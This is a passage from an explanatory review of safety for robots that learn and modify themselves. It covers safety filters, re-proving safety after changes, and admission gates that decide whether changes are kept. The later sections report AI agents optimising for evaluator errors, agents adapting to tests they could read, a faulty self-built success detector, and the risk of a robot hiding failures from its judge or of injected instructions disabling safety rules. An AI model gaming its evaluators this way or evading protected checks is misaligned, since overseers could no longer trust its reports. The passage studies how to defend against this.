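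S2C finishes the filter before it starts training the task controller. *FAITH* (2026) trains both at once, with no safety term in the task reward. It stores earlier unsafe and borderline situations so that the filter doesn't forget them as the task controller changes.

### Stuck in front of an obstacle

A barrier-function filter can stop a robot indefinitely, even if a safe route to the goal exists. Suppose a robot that can drive in any direction is heading for a goal directly behind a person, and its task controller always commands a velocity straight towards the goal. When the robot reaches the edge of the half-metre circle around the person, the filter stops it from getting any closer. The command has no sideways component, so the nearest permitted velocity is zero, and the robot stays there until the person moves.

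If the robot arrives slightly to one side, part of its command points sideways and it slides around the circle. The resting point is therefore unstable, meaning that a small push frees the robot. A long table is worse because, wherever the robot meets the table's edge, the sideways part of its command moves it to the point nearest the goal, where it stops. This resting point is stable, so it traps robots that start from many different places.

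Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) try to remove these traps in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. For the simple linear controllers they study, at least one unwanted resting point always remains around an obstacle, so the best a designer can achieve is a single unstable one. Some routes pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot starting exactly between them is not steered towards either side.

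Their method tunes the task controller and the filter together. It adjusts how strongly the controller steers in each direction, how early the filter reacts, and how the filter measures the distance between the proposed command and the permitted ones. A program simulates many journeys and changes these settings to bring the robot closer to its goal, while the filter enforces the same safe set throughout.

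In a simulated workspace with five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After tuning, only unstable points remained, and the robot reached the goal in every test run. The simulated robot was a point that could change its velocity instantly, and the program had the location of every obstacle. Tuning would be much harder for a walking robot or in a moving crowd.

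A filter that samples plans can get stuck for a different reason. In the obstacle test described above, one filter searched around a single best guess and sometimes settled on an unhelpful direction. The robot deadlocked with that filter but reached the goal with the one that searched in several directions at once.

### Taking the filter away

Engineers may hope that a controller no longer needs a filter after training behind one for long enough. This would be useful for teams of robots, because a joint filter has to know every robot's position and proposed command, and the number of pairs that might collide grows with the square of the team's size. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while a controller that ran separately on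 each robot took 0.6 milliseconds.

But a filter can hide what the controller needs to learn, as happened with the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained on the backup's commands. If the filter replaces a proposal to accelerate with braking, the robot receives the same reward as if it had proposed braking, so the reward doesn't teach it to prefer braking. The filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to get out of one.

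Gadipudi and colleagues tested two remedies in simulation. The first was to train the controller only on the commands that the robots carried out, instead of the ones they proposed. The second was to generate near-collision situations without putting any robot in them, compute the filter's response to each, and train the controller to imitate those responses. The table shows how often at least one collision occurred after the researchers removed the filter, in 300 runs per entry. All the controllers had trained in teams of three.

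| Training behind the filter | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed commands | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard learning, plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 13% |
| Executed commands, plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 7% |

The combined method had no collisions in 1,800 runs across the settings it had trained for when each robot used only what it could sense nearby. The team then flew groups of three and five small Crazyflie drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

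Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that if the controller imitates the filter closely enough, a robot can cross its safety margin only by a limited amount. Their bound on the chance of a collision also requires that the invented situations cover the ones the robots will meet. The bound applies only to a simple model in which robots set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, the researchers rely on tests. Above all, the bound depends on the particular controller, so anyone who retrains it has to measure the imitation error again, whereas a filter that stays in place needs no new proof. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also treats dependence on the filter as harmless as long as the filter keeps running.

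### Working next to people

The clearest measurements of how much performance physical robots lose to safety measures come from factories. Many robot arms that share space with workers use *speed and separation monitoring*. As *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes it, the arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows down when someone enters an outer zone, and stops when they enter an inner one. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 explains how to calculate the distances.

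Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use this formula for the radius R of the inner zone:

R ≥ v·t_r + v_h(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the arm's speed, a is its braking deceleration, t_r is the reaction time of the safety system and C allows for measurement error. The formula assumes that the person walks towards the arm at v_h = 1.6 m/s until it has stopped. For an arm that moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts in 0.1 seconds, R is 1.31 m before adding C. The distance the person is assumed to walk accounts for 0.96 m of that. At half the speed, R falls to 0.67 m.

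A large zone therefore permits a fast arm, but people who are only passing by keep stopping it. A small zone causes fewer stops but requires a slower arm. Bajrami and colleagues put a camera in two working factory cells and recorded people's movements over several shifts. Their program replayed the recordings against each possible zone, counted the stops it would have caused, and looked for the lowest value of

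c_s·λ + c_p(1 − v/v_nom)

where λ is the rate of stops, v is the highest speed the zone permits and v_nom is the arm's normal speed. The constants c_s and c_p convert stops and slow running into lost time. A safety engineer reviewed each recommendation before anyone changed the zone.

In one cell, the recommended zone had a radius of 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average. Two cells are too few to show what other factories could gain, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data out of the paper. Still, the new zone met the same separation requirement as the old one, so part of the lost output had come from how engineers had set up the cell.

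Bajrami and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Scalera and colleagues, who recalculated the zones continuously as the arm moved. This shortened tasks by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones under the same specification, and by up to 26.5% compared with another method that adjusts its zones. Scalera and colleagues assumed the system always knew exactly where the person was, which is harder to achieve on a factory floor.

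Stops also make a robot's output hard to predict. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) identifies them as a major source of variation in how long each work cycle takes. A planner who has to guarantee delivery times may find this variation more troublesome than a slightly lower average speed.

### An unavoidable price, or poor filters?

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robot systems, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. This fits the common view that more safety means less performance, which Oh and colleagues call a misconception. Their theorem supports their position for a robot with a perfect filter and unlimited time to learn, and the factory results suggest that better filters recover a useful part of the lost performance in practice.

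But a better filter can't make up for missing information. If the corridor robot can't detect whether the floor is wet, no filter can let it drive at 2 m/s on a dry floor and still keep it half a metre from the person on a wet one. A sensor that measured the floor's grip could let it drive at full speed when the floor is dry. The robot arm has the same problem with people, because most of its 1.31 m zone allows for a worker who might suddenly walk towards it. The zone can shrink safely only if the robot can reliably rule that out.

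## Can safety be proved again after a controller changes itself?

Suppose the corridor robot swaps its gripper for a heavier one. Its weight rises from 40 to 50 kg but its brakes supply the same force, so its braking falls from 2.0 to 1.6 m/s². The safety filter still uses the old figure. As the robot approaches a person at 1 m/s, the filter lets it continue until it is 0.75 m away, at the edge of the old safe set, and then brakes fully. The robot now needs 0.31 m to stop instead of 0.25 m, so it stops 0.44 m from the person, closer than the half-metre limit allows.

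As with the wet floor, the proof is valid, but it assumes braking of 2 m/s², so it doesn't apply to the robot with the new gripper.

A task controller behind a filter can change freely, but a change to anything the filter's proof relies on, such as the brakes or the sensors, may void that proof. Some robots have no filter, and engineers verify their whole plan of action instead. Any change to that plan may void the proof, so somebody has to prove safety again before the robot carries on.

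### Checking a plan after every change

Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on making this check fast in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human. Gordon considers the law too general to test directly, so designers have to translate it into specific rules, such as "never delete a user's file". In her scheme, a program checks these rules before the robot starts work and again each time the robot changes its plan. If a change breaks a rule, the robot can return to the old plan and try a different change.

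Each plan is a *finite-state automaton*, a fixed set of states with arrows that show where each action leads. A small plan for a robot that delivers medicine might look like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY | wait | EMPTY |
| EMPTY | load | LOADED |
| LOADED | drive | AT BED |
| AT BED | deliver | EMPTY |

The plan allows every endless sequence of actions that follows the arrows, and a rule holds if every allowed sequence obeys it. Gordon studied two kinds of rule. An *invariance* property forbids something at all times. If the medicine robot can't see behind itself, the rule might be "never reverse". A *response* property requires one action to lead eventually to another, as in "every load is eventually followed by a delivery". The plan above satisfies both of these rules.

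The next table shows four changes, each made to the original plan.

| Change | A sequence the new plan allows | Never reverses | Every load leads to a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "wait" | load, drive, deliver, load… | yes | yes |
| "Drive" now leads from LOADED back to LOADED | load, drive, drive, drive… | yes | no |
| Add "reverse" from LOADED to EMPTY | load, reverse, load, reverse… | no | no |
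| Add "charge" from EMPTY to EMPTY | charge, load, drive, deliver… | yes | yes |

Gordon proved that removing an arrow from a plan preserves every property, so the robot doesn't need to check anything afterwards. Every sequence the smaller plan allows was already possible under the old plan, and all the old sequences obeyed the rules.

This guarantee can hold even when the robot gets stuck. If the robot removes the "deliver" action, it can still load the medicine and drive to the bed, but then it has no next action. The plan still technically satisfies the response property because Gordon counts only sequences that go on forever, and this one stops. She therefore requires the robot to keep a next step for every situation and to check that the new plan isn't useless.

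Redirecting "drive" back to LOADED makes no new action possible, so it can't break a "never" rule. Gordon proved this for all changes that move an action onto a loop at the same state. But such a change can break an "eventually" rule, as this one does. Adding an arrow isn't guaranteed to preserve either kind of rule, so the controller has to be checked again. Here, adding "charge" is harmless but adding "reverse" is not.

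The guarantee for redirected actions also fails when several robots work together, although removing an action remains safe. In Gordon's main example, a rover must never deliver samples while a lander is transmitting to Earth. Suppose the lander changes its plan to keep transmitting at a point where it used to switch to receiving. The lander has gained no new action, but the rover still moves on to delivering, so it can now deliver samples while the lander is transmitting.

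### Checking only what changed

A full check of an invariance property visits every state the robot can reach and looks up every action there. In the medicine robot's plan, with three states and six possible actions (counting "reverse" and "charge"), that means 18 lookups. Gordon's incremental algorithm relies on the old plan having passed its check. After a change to one action in one state, it does the following:

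1. If the robot could never reach that state, accept the change.
2. Look up the changed action, and report a violation if a rule forbids it.
3. Find the state to which the action now leads. If the earlier check visited that state, stop. Otherwise, search onwards from there.

"Reverse" fails at step 2. "Charge" passes step 2 and leads to EMPTY, which the earlier check visited, so the algorithm stops after one lookup. Response properties need more work. A new arrow can put existing actions in a new order, so the algorithm has to search everything that can follow the change, even states it has already visited.

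Gordon timed the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three cooperating agents. With 45 states per agent, the combined plan had about 1.1 million entries. For invariance properties, rebuilding and checking the whole plan took an average of 0.40 seconds, while the incremental version took less than 0.002 seconds, making it more than 200 times faster. For response properties, the time fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds. None of the changes in these runs broke a rule, so these are the times for approving harmless changes.

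The article also reports a speed-up of half a billion times, but that figure comes from a cruder test for one kind of change and one kind of rule. The test took 6 microseconds, and a full check took 48 minutes. The full check listed every violation, more than 12,000 per run on average, while the quick test only accepted or rejected the change. On the larger plans, half of the quick test's results were false alarms. A false alarm makes the robot give up a harmless change, which lowers its performance but doesn't make it less safe.

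Gordon's method doesn't handle probabilities or deadlines, so a robot that delivers the medicine a year from now still meets the requirement to deliver it "eventually". The plans also contain no speeds or distances, so they can't represent how the heavier gripper affects the robot's braking.

### Changing the model and its proof together

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use a logic for systems that combine software with physical motion. Their safety claims have the form

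init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here ctrl is the control program and plant is the equations for the robot's motion. The formula means that if the robot starts in a state that satisfies init, its state will satisfy safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof.

One of their examples is a car that must stop before an obstacle. The central step of the proof is to show that each round preserves the condition

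distance > v²/(2B)

where B is the maximum braking. This is the corridor robot's margin without the extra half metre. Since B is a symbol, a program can replace it with a measured number throughout the model and the proof. For the heavier gripper, it would set B to 1.6 and obtain a proof for the new robot, which must begin to brake at 0.81 m instead of 0.75 m.

The new proof covers only a robot that starts in the new safe set. A robot that is 0.75 m from somebody and moving at 1 m/s when the number changes is outside that set, so the proof doesn't cover it. The robot should therefore change grippers while standing still, at least half a metre from anyone.

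Fulton and Platzer call such a revision a *verification-preserving model update*, meaning one that produces a new model and a proof for it. Other updates add a disturbance to the motion, replace a fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle, or work out simple equations of motion from recorded data. The proofs take a lot of computation, so engineers would normally prepare them before the robot starts work.

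### Discarding the wrong models

The robot may not know which of its prepared models is right. Suppose somebody has fitted one of three grippers and the robot can't tell which. It starts with three candidate models, each with its own proof.

| Braking in the model | Must start braking from 1 m/s at | Speed after 0.1 seconds of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 0.75 m | 0.80 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s² | 0.81 m | 0.84 m/s |
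| 1.2 m/s² | 0.92 m | 0.88 m/s |

KeYmaera X can turn each proof into two small programs that run on the robot. A *controller monitor* checks whether the proved control program allows a proposed command, and a *model monitor* checks whether the model fits the robot's latest observation. If the robot has several candidate models, at each step it drops those that conflict with the latest observation, then chooses a command that passes the controller monitor for every remaining model.

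At first, the robot has to brake at 0.92 m to be safe under the most conservative model. If it brakes once and its speed falls to 0.84 m/s, only the middle model remains, and from then on it can wait until 0.81 m to brake. A version of the algorithm looks for safe commands that will rule out wrong models, such as a short test of the brakes in an empty corridor. Real speed readings contain errors, so the models also have to allow for some noise, or the robot might discard the right one.

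Fulton and Platzer prove that the robot never enters an unsafe state, provided that one of the initial candidate models is accurate and that at least one command always satisfies all the remaining models. An accurate model never conflicts with an observation, so it stays on the list. Every command must satisfy all the models on the list, including the accurate one, whose proof guarantees that the next state is safe.

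The safety guarantee depends on at least one candidate model being accurate. If the robot meets a spill that cuts its braking to 0.8 m/s², all three models are wrong. The robot will detect this when it brakes, but by then it may be too close to the person to stop in time. The published algorithm also rejects a command only if it is unsafe under a remaining model, so once every model has been eliminated, it permits any command, including full acceleration towards the person. The theorem assumes this never happens. On a real robot, engineers would need to add a rule for this case, such as braking fully when no models remain.

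The main experiment simulated a car with adaptive cruise control, which follows another car without hitting it. An unknown factor scaled the effect of each acceleration command and changed between runs. The new method was compared with one the same researchers had published in 2018, which used a single model. The earlier method restricted the learner to verified commands as long as that model fitted the observations, but gave no guarantee when the model was wrong. Across 1,000 training runs, the earlier method had 204 crashes and the new one had none. The new method also earned more reward. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. The new method restored its full list of models at the start of each subtask.

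In these tests, the list of candidates included the true model, so the results confirm the theorem but can't show how often engineers would include it. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could have introduced errors that the proofs don't cover.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) describes another way to deal with false assumptions. Its shield is built on assumptions about its surroundings and monitors whether they hold. If one fails, the system uses its observations to rewrite the specification, weakening the robot's goals only when it has to. The case studies were a simulated mine pump and an Atari game. After a rewrite, the guarantee depends on assumptions inferred from what the system happened to observe, and those may also be wrong.

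### The Gödel machine

A robot could in principle require a proof before any change to itself. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal. One part of the program works on the goal while another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program would bring more expected reward than keeping the current one and continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

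Such proofs are very hard to find. The machine has to prove that a change is useful, which usually takes far more information than proving it safe. Proving that the robot with the heavy gripper will keep its distance requires a limit on its braking, while proving that the new gripper will earn more reward over the robot's lifetime requires the probabilities of all the objects, people and breakdowns it may meet. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length. If each step offers ten options, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own software, measures each new version on coding tests instead of requiring a proof.

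The other obstacle is logical, so faster computers won't remove it. Suppose the robot acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is safe, and it is considering a successor that works the same way. The robot might try to justify approving the successor with this argument: "My successor will act only if T proves the action safe. Whatever T proves is true. So my successor's actions will be safe."

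The middle step fails. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. If T could prove that conditional for every statement, it could also prove "driving into the person at full speed is safe", and its proofs would be worthless.

The robot can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that system sound. But that successor could then approve only robots that use a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have since found partial solutions.

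The obstacle doesn't affect the gripper example, because the robot changes its braking figure but not KeYmaera X, which people have decided to trust. No system has to prove its own reliability. The obstacle would arise only if the robot tried to replace the program that checks its proofs. Zhou and colleagues want an outside evaluator for a similar reason. A testing program that evaluated changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without improving.

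### Controllers made of rules

A controller is easier to check again if it consists of a short list of rules. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) proposes a procedure for such controllers. Explicit tests check for particular failures, and each failure has predefined remedies: add a rule, delete one or change which rule takes priority. The procedure then runs the repaired controller in simulations that were not used in the repair, and rejects it if it violates a threshold or a safety limit.

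The controller in the experiments managed the stock of a business with limited cash. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single rule change could fix them. Some repairs helped but broke a limit, so the procedure rejected them. The one repair that succeeded dealt with erratic ordering, which Garrone had caused by removing a rule that smoothed out the orders.

This result is modest and doesn't involve a robot. The procedure tests repaired controllers but proves nothing about them, and the successful repair fixed a fault whose cause was known. Still, each change is small enough for a person to read, and the procedure can end without accepting a repair.

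Rule lists also allow proofs. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses a language model to write the rules and a program called PRISM to check them. PRISM can calculate the probability that a controller meets a requirement, which Gordon's method couldn't do. If a check takes longer than 15 minutes, the controller counts as unverified. The paper also converts learned controllers into rule lists and checks those. The proof then covers the list, and it applies to the original controller only if the list makes the same choice in every state.

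### Which changes a proof can cover today

| Change | What somebody must prove again | Is this practical? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action from a finite plan | nothing | yes |
| Add or redirect an action in a finite plan | the changed action and whatever can follow it | yes, if the plan is small enough to search |
| Change a known physical quantity, such as braking | the same proof with a new number | yes, if the number is right |
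| Allow for a new kind of motion, such as a moving obstacle | a revised model and control program | sometimes, mostly before the robot starts work |
| Retrain a network behind a safety filter | nothing, as long as the filter's assumptions still hold | yes |
| Retrain a network that commands the motors directly | the behaviour of the whole network | only for small networks with few inputs |
| Replace the proof checker | that the new checker is sound | only if somebody trusts a checker outside the robot |

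Many capable robots now depend on large neural networks, whose safety is hard to prove again after retraining. Gordon's algorithm is fast because most of the plan stays the same and the robot can identify the part it changed. Retraining usually changes almost every weight a little, so there is no unchanged part to skip. If the old proof left some margin, it would still hold as long as no output had moved by more than that margin. But proving this for every possible input may be as hard as verifying the new network from scratch.

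Larger networks are also harder to verify. In the most common type of network, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input, and an exact verifier may have to consider many combinations of active and inactive units. The safety certificates that Clement and colleagues verified had 64 hidden units, which gives up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Good verifiers can rule out most of these at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motion, can have billions of weights.

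For these models, it is also unclear what to prove. The corridor robot's rule is about distance and speed, but the network receives an image. A proof would need someone to define which possible images show a person less than half a metre away, including people behind trolleys or under blankets. Designers of such robots therefore mostly rely on statistical tests to decide whether to keep a retrained network.

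A proof stays valid through retraining if it holds for every possible set of weights. *SEVerA* (2026) takes this approach with software agents that rewrite themselves. A language model proposes a program that contains adjustable parts, and a verifier proves that the program meets its strict requirements whatever values those parts take. Training can then adjust them to improve performance without invalidating the proof. The tasks included writing mathematical expressions and using software tools within a company's policies.

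For the corridor robot, such a program could set the speed to

min(speed chosen by the network, √(2a(d − 0.5)))

If the robot can measure the distance d and adjust its speed quickly enough, the second term ensures that it can always stop half a metre from a person who is standing still. This guarantee holds for any speed the network might choose, so retraining can't break it. Fitting the heavier gripper invalidates the guarantee until somebody changes a from 2.0 to 1.6.

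## Who decides whether a robot keeps a change it has made to itself?

When nobody can prove that a retrained controller is safe, the decision to keep it has to rest on trials. The admission gate turns the results into a decision. Luo and colleagues describe gates that keep a change only if a lower confidence bound on its benefit is positive. A robot that works near people also has to pass safety tests, so the full rule is:

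keep the change only if the lower bound on (J_new − J_old) is above 0 and no safety test fails

J measures how well a version does its job, for example the share of deliveries it completes. The lower bound is the smallest benefit still plausible after a given number of trials.

Suppose the corridor robot's old controller completes 80 of 100 medicine deliveries and its retrained one completes 86. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes an automated process for improving robot policies, gives a formula for the margin of error:

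w = 1.96·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ + 2)), with p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

where k is the number of successes in n runs. The margin here is 10.4 percentage points. The new controller could be about 5 points worse than the old one or 16 points better, so the gate doesn't keep it. If the six-point difference persisted, each version would need a little over 300 runs to confirm it.

Pairing the runs can reduce this number. The testers start both versions from the same positions and count the starts where only one succeeds. If the new version succeeds in six starts where the old one failed, and never the reverse, the chance of getting that result by luck is 1 in 64. If it succeeds in 15 starts where the old one failed and fails in nine where the old one succeeded, the net gain is also six, but luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 15% of the time.

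The safety tests also need a minimum length, because a short test may record no collisions even if the controller is dangerous. They also need a fixed limit on how often the controller hits someone, because a controller that does so in one run out of 200 is unacceptable even though it is better than one that does so in one out of 100.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between keeping a change and releasing it. Releasing a change means permitting the robot to operate with it under stated conditions. For example, a robot might keep a new controller but be allowed to run it only in an empty corridor until there is more evidence.

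### When the answer is "no solution found"

Testing a bad controller on a real robot can cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues published High Confidence Policy Improvement, a method that can judge a new controller from records of an old one. The user chooses a minimum performance and a confidence level, and the method returns a new controller only if the records show, at that confidence level, that it would perform above the minimum.

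The records describe what the old controller did, so the method gives more weight to runs that the new one would have been more likely to produce. Suppose the old controller slows down at a doorway half the time and the new one would do so 90% of the time. Each time the robot slowed down then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. These weights multiply over a run, so a run with 20 such choices gets a weight of about 127,000. A few long runs can therefore dominate the estimate and make the bound too loose to be useful. The method also works only if the old controller sometimes made the choices the new one would make.

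The Seldonian framework, published by Thomas and colleagues in 2019, lets the designer specify unwanted behaviours and a permitted chance of error for each. A Seldonian algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate controller and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't provide enough evidence that the candidate meets the designer's limits, the algorithm returns "no solution found". A robot would then keep its old controller, or stop if that one is unsafe too.

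Like the learning methods described earlier, both approaches assume that the data still describe the robot and its surroundings.

### Gates in recent robot experiments

*Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule for keeping changes, with no confidence bound. One AI agent controlled a simulated robot arm, and another revised the first agent's instructions, tools and control rules. Under this "champion–challenger" rule, a revision replaced the current version only if it succeeded in more of the same test cases. The researchers compared this with keeping every revision, then tested the final champions on 100 runs of different tasks. The original version succeeded in 51% of those runs.

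| Test cases per round | Success on the test cases, every revision kept | Success on the test cases, champion–challenger | Success on different tasks, champion–challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% → 0% | 20% → 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 10% | 30% → 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 15% | 40% → 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 42% → 38% | 41% → 60% | 67% |

The champion–challenger runs lasted 30 rounds, but the researchers stopped the other runs after 10 or 20 because performance was falling. With 100 cases per round, the gate rejected 22 of 30 revisions, and success on different tasks rose from 51% to 67%. With ten cases per round, the champion's score more than doubled on the cases used to select it but hardly changed elsewhere, because a revision could win by fixing two or three particular cases.

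The gate was still fairly crude. The researchers tested 20 revised versions on the different tasks, and those the gate had promoted averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.9% for those it had rejected. The researchers also ran only one champion–challenger campaign for each number of cases, so luck may explain part of the 16-point gain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, put a gate around a vision-language-action model. Their system, Robo-COP, retrains the model on its own successful movements and then tries the new version during ordinary work, with the old one as a fallback. It adopts the new version if three conditions hold:

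- The robot's overall success rate stays within a set tolerance of the old rate.
- The new version is about as reliable as the old one on skills that earlier updates added.
- A language model that reviews the records finds that the new version performs the skills it was trained for.

The last check matters because the fallback can finish a task after the new version has failed.

On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of the final test runs. A system that retrained every 30 trials and adopted every result reached 65.8%, and one that never retrained reached 64.8%. Robo-COP's gate rejected 5 of 12 candidates. But Robo-COP also chose when to retrain, so its eight-point lead over the system that adopted every result isn't due to the gate alone. On the three tasks that the original model could already do by itself, Robo-COP did worse than the system that never retrained, succeeding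 in 80.0% of runs against 89.3%.

The team also tested Robo-COP on a real arm, where average success over three tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from one adopted update, which raised successes on the first task from 7 to 14 out of 20. The gate rejected the update for the second task, and the system chose not to retrain for the third. When the researchers forced it to retrain for the third task and skipped the gate, successes fell from 8 to 4 out of 20. These results favour the gate, but with only 20 trials per task, chance could account for much of the difference.

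### A gate can be too strict

A gate that rejects every change a robot makes to itself lets no harmful changes through, but the robot stops improving. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) studied this problem in a simple simulation of a robot that pushes objects. The robot had to learn new tasks in turn without getting worse at old ones.

The most conservative gate used a range-based bound, which allows for the largest variation the scores could have. Suppose an update doesn't change the old skills at all. To confirm in a first check that none of three success rates has dropped by more than 5 percentage points, with a 5% overall chance of error, this gate needs 4,229 pairs of runs per comparison, or 25,374 runs in total. A paired test, which counts how often the two versions' results differ, needs only 117 pairs per comparison if the results never differ.

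Both gates then checked the same 256 proposed updates, with 2,000 runs available per decision. The range-based gate admitted none, while the paired test admitted 81 (31.6%), none of which broke the requirements. With 20,000 runs per decision, the paired test admitted 229 and the range-based gate still admitted none.

In a separate experiment, each decision affected what the robot learned next. "Replay" means the robot kept practising old tasks while it learned new ones.

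| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success | Success lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train only on the new task, keep every update | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Train with replay, keep every update | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired test | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The robot learned best with replay and no gate. About 6% of the replay updates broke a requirement, but only because they improved the new task too little. Almost every proposed update was good, so a gate could do little except delay progress. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, most proposed revisions scored no better than the current version. How much a gate helps therefore depends on how often the robot proposes bad changes, which its designers may not know in advance.

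Ma and Wu also show that a gate can miss forgetting if it compares every new version with the original. Suppose a skill's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A gate that allows a 5-point drop from the original would pass the last version, even though the robot has lost what it had learned. Their remedy is to make a later version the baseline once the gate has confirmed that it is at least as good.

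### A judge that the robot can rewrite

A gate is only as reliable as the program that decides whether each trial succeeded. *SEAR* (2026) describes a simulated robot agent that had to build its own success detector. In its first session, the agent used 16 attempts to calibrate a detector that checked whether objects were in the right place. Three of those attempts had failed, and in all three the object hadn't moved, so the calibration included no cases where an object moved but ended up in the wrong place.

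The detector later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 637 of them (91%). The agent stopped trying whenever the detector reported success, so those 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also saved the detector's result as a fact in its memory, and this carried over to every later session. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same setup but without that detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with identical setups often differed widely, so the detector may not account for the whole gap.

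This could happen without the agent cheating, because an unintentional error in the judge became a rule for ending attempts and nothing required the agent to check it again.

Luo and colleagues describe a similar failure in a 123-round simulation study. An agent kept adding skills that passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Its perception software couldn't represent a spatial relation that the task required. Most of the learning also went into the first steps of long sequences, and the agent had begun to optimise for the evaluator's errors.

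Errors of this kind can carry over to real hardware. *CriticHack* (2026) compares controllers trained with a learned visual reward to controllers trained on whether they completed the task. In each of 120 rounds, a real arm ran one controller of each kind. Only the visual-reward controller made a wrong-object error in 26 rounds, and only the task-completion controller did in nine.

Running more tests with the same faulty evaluator doesn't solve the problem. In a second simulation, Ma and Wu searched for actions that scored well in a simplified model of the world. After 256 tries, the model overestimated the true success rate by 40.8 percentage points. Using fresh simulated tests for each try didn't reduce the gap, which was 41.9 points, because the new tests contained the same modelling error.

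A *protected evaluator* is a test that the software being tested can neither read nor alter. Software that can read a test can adapt to it, even without altering it. Luo and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark in which coding agents could query their development tests. The agents' scores fell by 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations of the tasks.

Even a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes and a robot proposes 100 of them, about five will get through. Ma and Wu lower the permitted error rate with each attempt and require fresh trials every time. For an overall limit of 5%, they allow about 3% on the first attempt, 0.8% on the second and 0.03% on the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, but later changes need more and more evidence.

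### Rules outside the updater's reach

Designers can put the software that evaluates changes in a separate system, which the updating software can call but not edit. For example, ENPIRE's coding agents can change how the robot trains but not what counts as a successful pin insertion. Luo and colleagues report that people guide the initial stage, which sets up the protected services.

RegenHarness applies the same principle to the rules for accepting changes. It lets an updater revise a robot agent's task templates, recovery policies and similar software. As Luo and colleagues describe it, a revision must meet four requirements:

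- It preserves the rules for safety and for recording evidence.
- It passes a designated set of tests for lost abilities.
- It improves a measure that was chosen in advance.
- It receives authorisation for release.

The updater can't weaken these requirements. RegenHarness has run on a real four-legged robot, but that deployment documented how the software operated and didn't measure whether the revisions helped.

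Luo and colleagues recommend giving the updater access only to the files, networks and motors it needs for the current experiment. A separate service should control the emergency stop, the workspace limits and the safety-critical calibration. The judge's inputs also need protection, because a robot that can't edit its grasp checker might still move the camera so that a slipping object is out of view. Zhou and colleagues add that an updater may read instructions hidden in logs or other text, and that such text must never be able to change the safety requirements or disable the stopping mechanism.

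However, the judge must change as the robot improves. While the robot still misses most of its grasps, a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table is good enough. A more capable robot may lift the object every time but crush it. The judge then needs a force sensor, because the original goal was to lift the object without damaging it.

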